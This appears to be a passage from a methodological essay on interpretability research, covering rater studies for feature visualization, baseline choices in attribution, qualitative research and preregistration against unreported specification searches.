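Feature visualization requires people to describe the images. In another hypothetical study, a researcher picks 20 units at random and visualizes each under six specifications, which combine three penalty weights with two parameterizations (pixels and frequencies). With five random seeds per specification, this produces 30 images per unit, or 600 in total.

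Each rater sees all five images from one specification and describes what the unit detects. Showing all five prevents anyone from picking the clearest seed. Four raters for each unit and specification would provide 480 descriptions. Other people, who don't know which settings produced the images, then judge whether pairs of descriptions mean the same thing.

Suppose descriptions disagree in 35% of pairs from the same specification and 50% of pairs from different ones. The settings then account for the extra 15 percentage points, and the rest is ordinary disagreement between people. Repeating the study on a network with random weights would show how often raters agree when the network has learned nothing.

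For attribution, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist. Its main principle is that researchers should report the assumptions behind a heat map, including what absence means, the baseline, the path, and which altered inputs the method samples. They argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present one result as *the* correct attribution. This is right when different baselines correspond to different questions, but not when the researcher treats them as interchangeable.

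Suppose a researcher suspects that a classifier recognizes horses by a photographer's watermark. They could register the claim that the watermark gets more credit than the horse in at least 80% of 200 new photographs, and test it with black, average-colour and blurred baselines. The researcher uses the black and average-colour baselines to answer the same question, so they calculate a flip rate for those two and report the blurred baseline separately. They don't need to vary the number of integration steps, because the completeness check shows when there are enough.

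If the study also compares attribution methods, the researcher should register several faithfulness metrics and the rule each one uses to replace pixels. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting disagreements between metrics, since a method that ranks first on one can rank last on another. They suggest that when two methods disagree, the researcher first check that both explain the same output, score the same kind of feature, and use the same baseline and definition of absence. The next step is to rerun each method with more samples or steps to measure its numerical error.

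The watermark claim also allows a more direct test, which is to remove the watermark and see whether the classifier still recognizes the horse.

### Qualitative research in a young field

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on standard measurements. Researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to compare, and a single number can leave out what matters. In their team's work, a new way of training feature dictionaries looked promising based on summary statistics, but when the researchers looked at the features, they found that the statistics were misleading. A preregistered test of the same statistics could have led to the same wrong conclusion.

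One suggestion is to look for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or an artifact of the measurement. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells are an example. It wouldn't matter if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects first, because one clear view was enough to show that cells exist.

This is a good defence of exploratory work and of claims that something exists, but it doesn't establish how common a pattern is or what it means. The structure may also have another source. Olah and Jermyn warn that attribution maps can copy their striking detail from the photograph. The same warning applies to feature visualization when a learned prior supplies realistic objects. Olah and Jermyn also acknowledge that qualitative researchers can easily fool themselves.

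Preregistration allows exploration, and Vaccaro suggests confirming important findings in a new registered study. Lan and colleagues think the field benefited from a flexible start, and they want guidelines to set minimal requirements rather than serve as a checklist of correctness. It makes sense to register when a researcher moves from "this unit has an interesting picture" to a general claim, or when other people will rely on the result.

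### Compute costs and unreported searches

Large grids can take a lot of compute. In the politeness study, 60 steered runs on 200 prompts produce 12,000 replies, and the 19 random repetitions bring the total to about 240,000. This may be feasible for short replies from a small model but not for long ones from a large model.

Researchers can save compute by testing a random sample of specifications. If the true modal share is 65%, a random 30 of the 120 specifications will usually give an estimate within about 15 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a robust result from a very fragile one, but not to find every interaction between settings. Researchers should draw the sample before seeing the results and make sure it includes every option of every setting. Using fewer prompts for all the vectors, real and random, also saves compute but makes each verdict less certain.

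Some studies are cheap to run. Asjad spent $6.06 in total on model calls, and the number of suitable programs, rather than cost, was the main limit on the sample size. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. Shared code lets readers rerun the published version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones, and few reviewers have time to explore alternatives.

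Asking for the exploratory history won't stop a dishonest researcher from searching in private and then registering the specification that worked. New test data offer better protection, especially if someone else writes them after the registration. Asjad wrote 20 new programs after fixing the plan, so that no existing model could have memorized them. He warns, however, that an author who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally write examples that favour it. In the politeness study, a colleague who doesn't know which settings worked during exploration could write the 100 confirmatory prompts.
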